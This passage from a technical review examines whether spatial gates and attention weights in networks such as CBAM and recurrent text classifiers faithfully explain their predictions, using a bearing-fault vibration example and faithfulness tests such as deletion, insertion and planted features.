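| Convolution, width 3 | 80 + 2 × 32 = 144 | 12 ms | 32 readings |
| Gate computed over 7 cells | 144 + 6 × 32 = 336 | 28 ms | 32 readings |

Impacts from an outer-race fault are 9.3 ms apart, or about 112 readings. Every cell therefore covers at least one impact. An input of 2,000 readings produces 59 gates, and each gate draws on about three impacts.

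The gates could still rise and fall in time with the impacts. The cells are 32 readings apart, so there are about 3.5 cells per impact, and a filter may respond mainly to impacts near the middle of its window. Peaks 9.3 ms apart would then be evidence that the gates vary at the fault rate. But the readings responsible for a peak could lie up to 14 ms to either side of it, so an engineer couldn't tell which impact produced a given peak.

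Such a map is better suited to isolated or long events. A single knock in an otherwise quiet recording can affect 10 or 11 neighbouring gates, so the map can locate it to within a few hundredths of a second. The map could also distinguish a noisy first half from a quiet second half. It can't show which frequency matters, because each gate multiplies all channels alike. It also can't reveal that a network relies on a steady 180 Hz hum, because the hum is present throughout the recording.

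A narrower convolution in the spatial branch would make the map sharper. With 3 cells instead of 7, a gate would draw on 208 readings, or 17 ms. Woo and colleagues chose the wider version for images, reasoning that the module must cover a broad area to identify important regions. But the error with a 3 by 3 convolution was 22.68%, which differs from the wider version's error by only about 10 images out of 50,000.

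In a full CBAM module, a spatial gate depends on more than 336 readings, because the channel gates depend on the whole recording and multiply the activations before the spatial branch receives them. A loud burst at the end of a recording can therefore change a spatial gate at the beginning.

### Stretching a map over the input

Researchers usually display the gates by enlarging the map to the size of the input and laying it on top. In *Learning what and where to attend*, for example, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) placed their attention modules in layers with 14 by 14 positions. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each position corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel square. Enlarging the map makes it look detailed, but laying it over the input assumes that each gate describes only the pixels beneath it.

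Earlier layers have already mixed those pixels with their surroundings. In the vibration example, an overlay would assign 32 readings to each gate, although the cell the gate multiplies covers 144. The windows also overlap, so each reading away from the ends of the recording falls within four or five cells. If one of their gates is set to zero, the reading can still affect the diagnosis through the other three or four cells.

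Later layers mix the cells again. For instance, a filter may subtract a cell from its neighbour to detect a sudden rise in vibration. A cell with a low gate then serves as the quiet baseline for that comparison, so changing it could change the label, even though the overlay would show the cell as unimportant.

A network can also have more than one spatial map. Woo and colleagues put a module in every block of their residual networks, so a ResNet-50 has 16 spatial maps at four resolutions. An explanation that shows only one map leaves out the effect of the other 15.

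### What passes around the gate

In a residual network, Woo and colleagues apply CBAM to the output of each block's convolutions, before the skip connection adds the block's input. If x is the value carried by the skip connection and f the value from the convolutions, the result at one position is

y = x + s × f

The gate s multiplies only f. Suppose x is 3 and f is 2 at two positions, with gates of 0.9 and 0.1. The results are 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 and 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2. The first gate is nine times the second, but the first result is only 1.5 times the second. Even with a gate of zero, the result would still be 3.

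The effect of the gates depends on how large f is compared with x. If f were 0.2, the results would be 3.18 and 3.02, and a map with strong contrast would have almost no effect on the next layer. Linsley and colleagues included the skip connection so that the network could adjust how much attention to apply. A picture of the gates doesn't show this adjustment. Multiplying each gate by the size of f and comparing the product with x would give a better idea of where the module made a difference, but not of whether later layers used it.

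### The case for reading spatial gates

Spatial gates have two advantages as explanations. They are part of the calculation that produces the label, so we know the network multiplied its activations by the gate values. They also require no extra computation, whereas Grad-CAM needs an additional backward pass to compute gradients, and methods that hide parts of the input need many more runs. RISE, for example, scores regions by masking the image at random, and *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) used 4,000 masks for it.

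Spatial gates are also easier to interpret than channel gates, because they can be placed on the input without first working out what a channel responds to. *SAUNet* (2020), which presents a network for outlining structures in medical images, says that users can extract spatial attention maps and view them as heatmaps, but that SE blocks offer no obvious way to interpret them. The Stripe Observation does not extend to spatial attention, so a spatial map can at least contain information about the particular input.

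An engineer could probably use an attention map to rule out parts of a recording with more confidence than to identify the decisive part, provided that the gates for the excluded parts are very close to zero and nothing bypasses them, such as a skip connection. A cell with such a gate passes on almost nothing. If all the cells that cover a stretch of signal have such gates, the content of that stretch can hardly have contributed to the label, except by influencing the gates themselves. A high gate only lets the activations through, and later layers may ignore them.

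### The pictures in the CBAM paper

Woo and colleagues supported their account of attention with Grad-CAM heatmaps, computed at the last convolutional layer of three networks (a plain ResNet-50, one with SE blocks and one with CBAM) for a set of ImageNet validation images. In these examples, the CBAM network's heatmaps covered the target objects better than the other networks' heatmaps did, and its probabilities for the correct class were higher. They suggested that CBAM improves accuracy by directing attention accurately and reducing noise from irrelevant clutter.

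These heatmaps show how the whole trained network responds to an image, not the values of the gates. Training with CBAM changes all the filters, so the network could use more of each object even if its spatial gates were nearly uniform. The heatmaps are therefore some evidence that CBAM changes what the network uses, but they do not show whether a user can learn this from the gates. Comparing the gates with the Grad-CAM maps for the same images would have addressed that question more directly.

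Woo and colleagues also reported no score for how well the maps covered the objects, so the size of the improvement across the data set is unknown. Better coverage would not make a map more faithful. For example, if a network recognises a dog by its face, a faithful map should leave out the body.

Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, used similar evidence for radar images of military vehicles. They added SE, ECA or CBAM to a ResNet-18 and trained each version three times. Average accuracy was 97.26% for the plain network, 97.45% with SE, 97.30% with ECA and 97.66% with CBAM. With random noise added to the images, CBAM's advantage grew to 1.3 percentage points. They called the attention networks more explainable based on Grad-CAM maps for four images. The maps for these networks highlighted the whole vehicle,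 while those for the plain network highlighted parts of it or areas outside it.

However, Fein-Ashley and colleagues note that radar classifiers often learn from background noise. If the plain network learned from that noise, its map was faithful, and the attention networks' maps look better only because those networks rely less on the noise.

Differences between Grad-CAM maps can also come from Grad-CAM itself. Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier (2024), in *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans*, compared heatmaps from several networks with maps of the image regions that people found informative. For ConvFormer, the rank correlation was −0.04 with standard Grad-CAM and 0.71 after they changed Grad-CAM to remove negative activations before adding up the channels and to discard weak values. For a ResNet-50, it rose from 0.61 to 0.71.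 They chose the cut-off for weak values to fit the same human maps, so the improved scores may be somewhat too high. Still, a module that changes the signs of activations could make Grad-CAM maps look better or worse without changing which regions the network uses.

### Do modules improve explanation maps?

Gonçalves, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Attention Mechanisms for Medical Applications*, tested the idea with other explanation methods. They added SE or CBAM to DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 and trained all versions on retina photographs, skin images and chest X-rays. They then produced maps with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, and with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network.

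Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the important pixels did not become more concentrated as the attention mechanism became more complex. There was no apparent correlation between the use of attention and how the maps looked. Changing the underlying network made a more visible difference, and ResNet-50 generally gave less noisy maps than DenseNet-121. Attention didn't reliably improve accuracy either, and the networks without it often did better when training data were scarce.

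The finding by Gonçalves and colleagues helps balance the CBAM pictures, but it has a similar weakness. They judged the maps by eye, showed 11 example images and acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. Their result makes a large and consistent visual improvement unlikely for these tasks, but they could have missed a small one.

Linsley and colleagues scored networks numerically against maps made by people. In an online game, 1,235 people painted the parts of ImageNet pictures that they considered most informative for recognising the object. The researchers compared these maps with the strength of each network's activations at every location, and scaled the scores so that 100 equals the average agreement between two people. Maps from two people looking at unrelated pictures score about 31.

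The plain ResNet-50 scored 43.6 and the version with SE blocks scored 64.4, the clearest sign in these studies that a module can make a network's maps more plausible. But the SE network was less accurate on this data set, with an error of 66.2% compared with 63.7%, so a module can improve plausibility without improving accuracy. The size of the gain in plausibility is uncertain because an appendix to the same work describes a score of 63 as consistent with a ResNet-50 without attention.

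### Reading the gates directly

The scores above come from activations rather than gates, but Linsley and colleagues also examined the output of their attention module, GALA, which combines SE-style channel attention with a spatial branch. They enlarged its attention maps, kept the strongest areas and compared these with outlines of animals and vehicles in 2,055 photographs. They measured the overlap as intersection over union, which is the area that the map and the object share divided by the total area that the two cover.

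With ordinary training on class labels, the maps highlighted a mixture of objects and background, and their average overlap score with the objects was only 0.03. When the researchers also trained the module to match the human maps, the average rose to 0.26. A small map scores low even if it lies entirely inside an object, but the researchers kept the same number of strong positions in both conditions, so map size doesn't explain the difference.

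GALA's gates range from −1 to 1, so a strongly negative gate reverses the sign of an activation instead of suppressing it. Linsley and colleagues displayed the overall magnitude of the gates at each location, which makes reversal look the same as emphasis. CBAM's gates are always positive, so they can't reverse an activation's sign.

Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, compared spatial gates with recordings of where people looked. Their module used all the channels, not just their averages and maxima as CBAM's does. Their score is 0.5 for a map unrelated to gaze and 1 for a perfect match. As a baseline, they used the activation strength at each location in networks without attention.

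For classifying bird species with a ResNet, the gates scored 0.666 and the baseline activations 0.692. The gates were also slightly worse on VGG and slightly better on AlexNet. Adding the module raised the ResNet's accuracy from 53.4% to 55.0%, even though the gates matched human gaze less closely than the plain network's activations did.

Results were better when the task was to outline the most prominent object in a picture. Across two data sets and three networks, the gates matched gaze better than the baseline in five of six cases. For AlexNet on one data set, the score rose from 0.636 to 0.720. This makes sense because the training data for outlining marks which pixels belong to the object, whereas a class label gives no location. Most fault classifiers train on class labels alone, so the bird result is probably the better guide to them.

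Agreement with people is a test of plausibility, but regions that people ignore may still be useful to a network. Gomez and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness instead, using microscope images of human embryos at 16 stages of development. They compared four networks with built-in spatial attention to five explanation methods applied to a plain ResNet-50. All the networks classified about 70% to 71% of the images correctly.

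A deletion test hides the highest-ranked regions first, and a faster fall in the predicted score is better. Three of the four attention networks did better on this test than every method on the plain network. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and reveals the highest-ranked regions first. All four attention networks did worse on this test than every method on the plain network. Either test alone would have supported a clear conclusion about attention maps, but the two results point to opposite conclusions.

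Part of the reason may be that each attention map was tested on its own network. For BR-NPA, the attention network with the best deletion score, keeping mainly the highlighted regions lowered the predicted score by 91% on average, and keeping mainly the other regions lowered it by 89%. Almost any masking apparently lowers this network's predicted score sharply, which would give even an uninformative map a good deletion score. Running the same test with random maps on each network would show how much of the advantage comes from the attention map.

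## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Many networks that process sequences use attention weights that sum to a fixed total, unlike the gates in an SE block or CBAM, which can all be high at once. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether these weights explain a network's output. Most of the experiments used text classifiers, but the weights are computed the same way for sequences of sensor readings.

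### Softmax attention

Suppose a network divides a recording into time steps. An encoder, often a recurrent network that reads the steps in order and carries a memory from each step to the next, produces a list of numbers hₜ for step t, called its hidden state. The attention module computes a score uₜ from each hidden state, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights:

αₜ = exp(uₜ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

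The module then combines the hidden states into a single summary, c = Σₜ αₜhₜ, and the classifier computes the label from c.

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so one step can gain weight only if others lose it. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sigmoid gates for the same scores are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but raises all three gates above 0.95. A softmax weight therefore shows only how a step scored relative to the other steps in the same recording. Even if nothing in a healthy recording stands out, the weights sum to 1, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum will still show a peak.

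Some monitoring models, including several for bearings, attend over time steps, and others attend over sensors. The text experiments apply most directly to models with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer, and less directly to others. A film review may depend on one word, whereas a damaged bearing produces evidence of the damage with every impact. Deleting a word often leaves a readable sentence, but setting a pressure to zero may create a reading that the plant never produces. A recurrent text encoder mixes information from all the words before the model weights them, while a model with a separate encoder for each sensor keeps the sensors separate until that step.

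### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights that faithfully explain a model's output should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the output. They tested this on seven binary text classification tasks, including film reviews and hospital records, and on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

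They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The average rank correlation was 0.37 for film reviews, but only 0.08 and 0.13 for the baseball and hockey classes of newsgroup posts. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 for both tasks. Ye and colleagues later found an even weaker correlation for SE gates.

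A text contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking can lower a rank correlation. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but they also measured how much the output changed when they left out each word. These leave-one-out scores correlated better with the gradients than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, even though irrelevant words should have lowered both correlations.

Next, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing its hidden states. The median change in the output was often small, even when one word had a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the difference was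 close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases.

Hospital records that the network labelled as diabetic were an exception. A few words identify the disease, and moving attention weight away from them changed the output considerably. A system log with one decisive error message may resemble these records, while a vibration signal with many similar impacts is probably closer to the film reviews.

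### Why the weights can change so freely

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, traced the problem to the encoder. If the classifier computes a class score y = w · c + b from the summary, then, because the weights sum to 1,

y = Σₜ αₜrₜ, where rₜ = w · hₜ + b

Here rₜ is the score that the classifier would give if step t had all the weight. If rₜ is 3 at every step, y is 3 whatever the weights are. Recurrent encoders tend to make the scores similar across steps because they carry evidence from informative words to their neighbours. In the standard model for news topics, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89.

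The formula also gives the effect of removing a step and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. The score falls by

αₜ(rₜ − y) / (1 − αₜ)

so a step with a large weight has little effect if its own score is close to the average. In a bearing network, the hidden state for a quiet interval can carry evidence from the impacts on either side. A high weight on that interval would then look wrong on a heatmap even though the network is using the impacts.

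Tutek and Šnajder's remedy was to keep each hidden state close to its own input. They added a penalty to the training objective,

(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

where eₜ is the list of numbers that represents word t, T the number of words and δ the strength of the penalty. On film reviews, they measured the F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. Shuffling the weights lowered it by 13.4 points in the standard model and by 43.3 points with the penalty. The cost in ordinary performance was small, from 88.3 to 87.1. In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers instead of one, shuffling cost only 1.4 and 21.3 points, so deeper encoders may weaken the remedy. Tutek and Šnajder do not consider it sufficient to guarantee faithful explanations.

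### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the hidden states by importance. This feature claim does not require tracing a hidden state back to a word. They trained models to sort questions by topic and reviews by rating, then set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed.

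Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random item. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the predicted class. That share is high given that these models typically attended over ten or fewer sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the class changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by gradient, the output's sensitivity to each weight. A better ranking should need fewer removals. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

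Predictions changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, which combined each word with at most two neighbours on either side, than with recurrent encoders. Without any encoder, they changed sooner still, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. A fault classifier with a few narrow convolutions should therefore have more informative attention weights than one with a recurrent encoder.

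### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but challenged Jain and Wallace's experiments on alternative weights. A network learns its attention module together with its other layers, so the weights depend on the hidden states and the classifier depends on the weights. Jain and Wallace had kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for new weights separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights.

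Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different weights. For each text, it minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

where a is the second model and b the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, KL measures how far apart their weights are, and λ sets the balance. On film reviews, one such model reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 while its predictions differed by only 0.014. Alternative models do exist, then, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the search on individual texts had considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can change.

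They also objected that the original experiments lacked a baseline for how much the weights normally vary. When they trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points, the weights were stable for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those patients' records less surprising.

Learned attention barely improved results on some tasks. For news topics, the F1 score was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights on every word. The difference was larger for diabetes, where the scores were 0.775 and 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a task in which attention is unnecessary cannot show whether attention explains anything, and they dropped both news tasks from their later tests.

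Their last objection was that an explanation need not be unique, so a second explanation does not make the first one false. The model combines the words of a film review, 179 on average, into a single number, and many sets of weights can produce the same result.

To check whether the attention weights contained useful information, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without context. The table shows this network's F1 scores.

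| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were the most useful for three of the four tasks and nearly tied for the fourth. Learned weights are therefore not arbitrary and tend to mark words that help predict the label. But this does not establish that the original model relied on those words. A recurrent network that monitors bearings could rely on electrical hum encoded in every hidden state and still put its attention weight on the impacts, and those weights would help a simpler classifier.

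Jain and Wallace's results show that a heatmap is not the only possible account of a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, similarly describes their critique as showing that the output does not uniquely determine the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also concluded that the alternative models should make researchers hesitate to look for one true, faithful interpretation in attention.

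For a vibration signal, the strength of the objection depends on where the alternative weights fall. If they move from the third impact to the eleventh and the output stays the same, both maps may be correct. If they move to background noise instead, neither map can be trusted to show what the network used. Divergence alone can't distinguish these cases, a difficulty Tutek and Šnajder raised about the text experiments. With a bearing, an engineer could distinguish them by measuring how much of the alternative weight lies on the impacts.

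### High weights that count against the label

Softmax weights are always positive, so they cannot show whether a step supports or opposes the predicted class. Consider three steps with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and individual scores rₜ of 1, 4 and 2. The class score is 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2. Removing the first step raises it to (1.2 + 0.2)/0.4 = 3.5, so the step with the highest weight was lowering the score.

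Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the input element x\* with the largest explanation weight in absolute value and removes it. The change in the predicted class's probability is

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x\*)

If a weight is positive, ΔC should also be positive. If the weight and ΔC have opposite signs, the explanation violates faithfulness. Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine data sets of text and images. They used three ways of removing an element and averaged the results.

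| Explanation | Violations in simpler attention models | Violations in transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the input moves from a neutral baseline to its actual value. In transformers, which are networks built from many layers of attention, the attention weights did barely better than random scores. The best method for transformers, which combines attention and gradients across all layers, still had violations in 21.2% of cases.

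Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient helps because the gradient supplies a factor that the weight lacks. In the one-layer formula above, the gradient of y with respect to αₜ is rₜ, so the product αₜrₜ is exactly step t's term in the sum. An SE gate likewise lacks a factor needed to calculate its channel's contribution. The product αₜrₜ still assigns the contribution to a hidden state, which may contain evidence from other steps.

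The violation test checks only the top element and counts a tiny rise in probability the same as a large one, but its results show why a high weight should not be read as support for the label. A monitoring model might put most of its weight on a steady, healthy-looking stretch and still report a fault because of evidence elsewhere.

### Heatmaps and justified trust

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether heatmaps help people judge a model. They randomly assigned 180 participants to nine groups. Eight groups saw different kinds of explanation for a bird classifier's predictions, and one saw only the predictions. Participants then guessed which images the model would classify correctly. The study measured justified positive trust as the share of correctly classified images that participants expected the model to get right, and justified negative trust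 as the share of misclassified images that they expected it to get wrong.

Trust in the five heatmap groups did not differ significantly from trust in the group without explanations. Trust was significantly higher with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, and with those showing how an image would have to change to get another label. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

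Despite its title, the study did not test attention weights. Its heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and four other attribution methods, applied to a network without an attention module. The participants had no background in computer vision or deep learning. A vibration analyst who knows that the outer-race frequency is 107 Hz can check a heatmap in a way that they could not. The study is a reason to test whether explanations help engineers predict a model's errors, but it does not settle whether attention weights are faithful.

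### Tests and repairs since 2025

Transformers have replaced the recurrent networks used in the text classifiers of 2019, but recurrent networks are still used in monitoring. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network and a transformer to predict how many operating cycles a simulated aircraft engine has left. They then set the highest-ranked 20% of the sensor readings to zero. The prediction changed by 35.8 cycles when Integrated Gradients ranked the readings and by 12.6 when attention did.

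The comparison is limited because it used Integrated Gradients to explain the recurrent network but attention weights to explain the transformer. The attention weights also ranked only the time steps, so every sensor at a given step had the same rank. Deleting 20% of the readings therefore meant deleting all the readings from about 6 of the 30 steps, including those from sensors that may not have mattered. This lack of detail partly explains the gap between the methods and is a good reason not to use such weights to identify a sensor. Adding 5% noise to the input barely changed either method's ranking, so a stable heatmap is not necessarily faithful to the model.

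*CVTA* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model that attends over variables in irregular time series. Removing the three variables with the highest weights and rescaling the others caused a substantial and consistent rise in prediction error. However, the experiment compared this only with removing the three lowest-weighted variables, an easy test to pass. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing the highest-weighted items also had more effect than removing random ones, but gradients ranked the items' importance better than attention weights did.

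Combining attention with gradients has performed well in tests. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of predictions from hospital records, such as a patient's risk of death. Gradient-weighted attention beat random scores in all six combinations of model and task, and was more faithful than Integrated Gradients in four. It was also about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. The study did not test attention weights alone, so the result supports only the combination.

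*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) questions whether explanations should be judged against the output. It argues that attention influences the output only indirectly and may capture behaviour that output-based tests miss. This may be useful to someone studying how a network processes its input, but an engineer who wants to know why an alarm went off needs an explanation of the output.

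Another fix is to train the weights directly. Jain and Wallace suggested sparse attention, which concentrates on a few inputs. *Sea-Net* (2026), a time-series classifier, includes a training term for the spread of its attention weights, but a comparison of two matched models, one with the term and one without, found no measurable effect.

Other researchers train attention to match human judgements. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained it on words that people had marked as reasons for a label. They counted how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention weight, to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. For sentences about one thing helping or harming another, training reduced this count from 8.5 to 2.0 when the prediction was correct. For opinions in news articles, people preferred the trained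 attention maps to the untrained ones, but a reader still had to check 17 words, so training had made these maps more plausible without making them faithful. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the marked passages were too long and included words the model did not need.

*CAMAL* (2026) reports that training attention with outlines of the relevant image regions improved results on removal and insertion tests. But an attention map that covers the right object may do well because the object matters, even if the map ranks the object's parts badly. *CanopyFormer* (2026), which describes a model for mapping forest cover, controls for this by comparing deleting patches in order of attention with deleting forest patches first. Supervised attention has to beat the forest-first order to show that it ranks patches by how much the model relies on them. Unsupervised attention did little better than random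 order and clearly worse than forest-first order. A bearing model trained to attend to impacts would need a similar control, in which the tester deletes impacts without using the attention weights to choose among them.

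## Testing an explanation against a known answer

Most experiments on attention weights compare them with gradients, other saliency scores or human judgement, any of which can be wrong about what a particular network uses. A stricter test uses a case with a known answer, or makes a controlled change and measures its effect on the output. Engineers can plant a feature in artificial data, mark the fault in real data, remove parts of the input, or alter the attention module itself.

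### Planting a feature

If the classes differ in only one place, and the tester chose that place, a correct map should point to it. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes a software package that builds such data for time series. Each artificial recording is a sum,

x = n + f

where n is a background, such as random noise, and f is a pattern that depends on the class and is zero outside a short window. In Baer's example, a recording has 100 time steps and the window covers 30 of them at a random position. It contains a smooth pulse in one class and a burst of oscillation in the other. The package stores the window's position as a mask, a list with 1 for every step inside the window and 0 for the rest. The tester trains a classifier, produces a map for each test recording and scores it against the mask.

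Suppose a map divides 100 points among ten time steps as 4, 5, 10, 30, 20, 8, 15, 4, 3 and 1, and the mask covers steps 4 to 6, where the burst was planted. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines relevance mass accuracy as the share of the total that falls inside the mask, here 58/100 = 0.58. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked steps as the mask contains and measures the fraction that fall inside it. The top three steps are 4, 5 and 7, and only 4 and 5 are in the mask, so the score is 2/3.

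AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses the whole ranking. Going down the list, precision is the share of steps so far that lie in the window, and recall is the share of the window found so far. The three window steps come first, second and fifth, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/5. Averaging these values gives an area of about 0.87. A random ranking would score about 0.3, because the window covers 30% of the steps. To compare windows of different lengths, testers can rescale the area,

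AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the window's share of the recording. The example scores 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Relevance mass is a poor score for sigmoid gates because they rarely come close to zero. If the gates are 0.9 at the three window steps and 0.6 at the other seven, the ranking is perfect but the relevance mass is only 2.7/6.9 = 0.39. The two ranking scores avoid this problem. Channel gates have no position, so none of these scores applies to them.

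### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

A planted feature is the right answer only if the network relies on it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the class. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have left out the central objects, and so would have scored lower when compared with the planted features.

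The tester can also create a shortcut for the network by accident. Scaling every recording to the same variance, a common preparation step, can produce the kind of difference in overall signal statistics that Baer warns about. Suppose each recording is noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a sine wave in a window covering 40% of the recording, with amplitude 1 in one class and 2 in the other. The total variances are 1 + 0.4 × 1²/2 = 1.2 and 1 + 0.4 × 2²/2 = 1.8. After scaling to a variance of 1, the noise outside the window has a standard deviation of 0.91 in one class and 0.75 in the other, so a network could often separate the classes from the background alone.

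Zhang and colleagues set their network's weights by hand so that they would know the correct explanation exactly. Their main network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and reports the most common colour, so every coloured pixel matters equally. However, this provides a known answer only for a network that was not trained.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels with random ones, which nothing in the original data could predict, and altered the inputs according to the new labels. They then trained a network as usual. If it scores far above 50% on new data, it must be using the alteration.

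In one experiment, researchers gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with softmax attention classified over 97% of test reviews correctly, so it must have relied on these articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. This counts against the input claim for this network, but not necessarily against the feature claim, because a recurrent encoder spreads information to neighbouring hidden states.

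The outcome also varied between training runs. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label. Over 11 runs, these articles received 15.9% of the attention weight on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so a convincing attention map from one network is weak evidence about the next network trained on the same data.

An engineer could apply this method to bearings by taking healthy recordings, labelling them at random and adding a burst of ringing to those labelled "faulty". The network may then recognise the "healthy" class by the absence of a burst. An absence has no particular location, so only the masks for recordings with a burst are worth scoring.

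### Marking the fault in real data

For real data, an expert can create a mask by outlining a scratch on a photograph or calculating where a fault should appear in a spectrum. The attention map can then be compared with the mask using the same scores as for planted features, or using intersection over union. The pointing game is a simpler score that counts a hit when the map's highest point lies inside the mask.

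A bearing network might take the envelope spectrum as its input. For a recording of a sixth of a second, the spectrum has a line every 6 Hz, or 100 lines up to 600 Hz. For an outer-race fault, the mask could contain the three lines nearest to each of the first five multiples of 107.3 Hz, or 15 lines in all. A map that gives every line equal relevance then has a relevance mass of 0.15, and a useful map has to score well above that.

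A high score shows that the map is plausible, but not that it is faithful. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road, so a correct map scores lower if the expert has outlined only the car. Plausibility and faithfulness can also differ in inspection. On product photographs, Jia and colleagues found that the network with the best overlap with defect outlines had the worst deletion score for its built-in maps.

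### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test needs no mask. The tester removes the input piece by piece, highest-ranked parts first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve,

D = ∫₀¹ P(c | x without its top-ranked share q) dq

where c is the predicted class. A fast fall gives a low score, which is good.

Suppose the probability is 1.0 at the start and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after removing each quarter of a recording. Joining the points with straight lines gives

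D = ¼ × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.3625

where each term in brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities. The tester then needs the score of a random order for comparison. A random score of 0.64 would mean that the map has found something, and one of 0.36 that it has not.

The insertion score is the matching area when the tester starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked parts first,

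I = ∫₀¹ P(c | only the top-ranked share q of x) dq

so a high score is good. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, while insertion begins with an artificial one. It also reports that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. For time series, however, *TimeREISE* (2022) reports that the noisy, spiky maps of gradient methods suit insertion better. The shape of a map can evidently change its score, in a direction that may depend on the data.

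RISE is a useful reference for both tests because it requires only the network's inputs and outputs. It multiplies the input by N random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability that the network gives to the class:

S(i) = [1/(N m)] Σₙ P(c | x × Mₙ) Mₙ(i)

Here Mₙ(i) is the value of mask n at position i, and m is the average mask value. A position scores high if the probability tends to be high when that position is visible. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 for RISE, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

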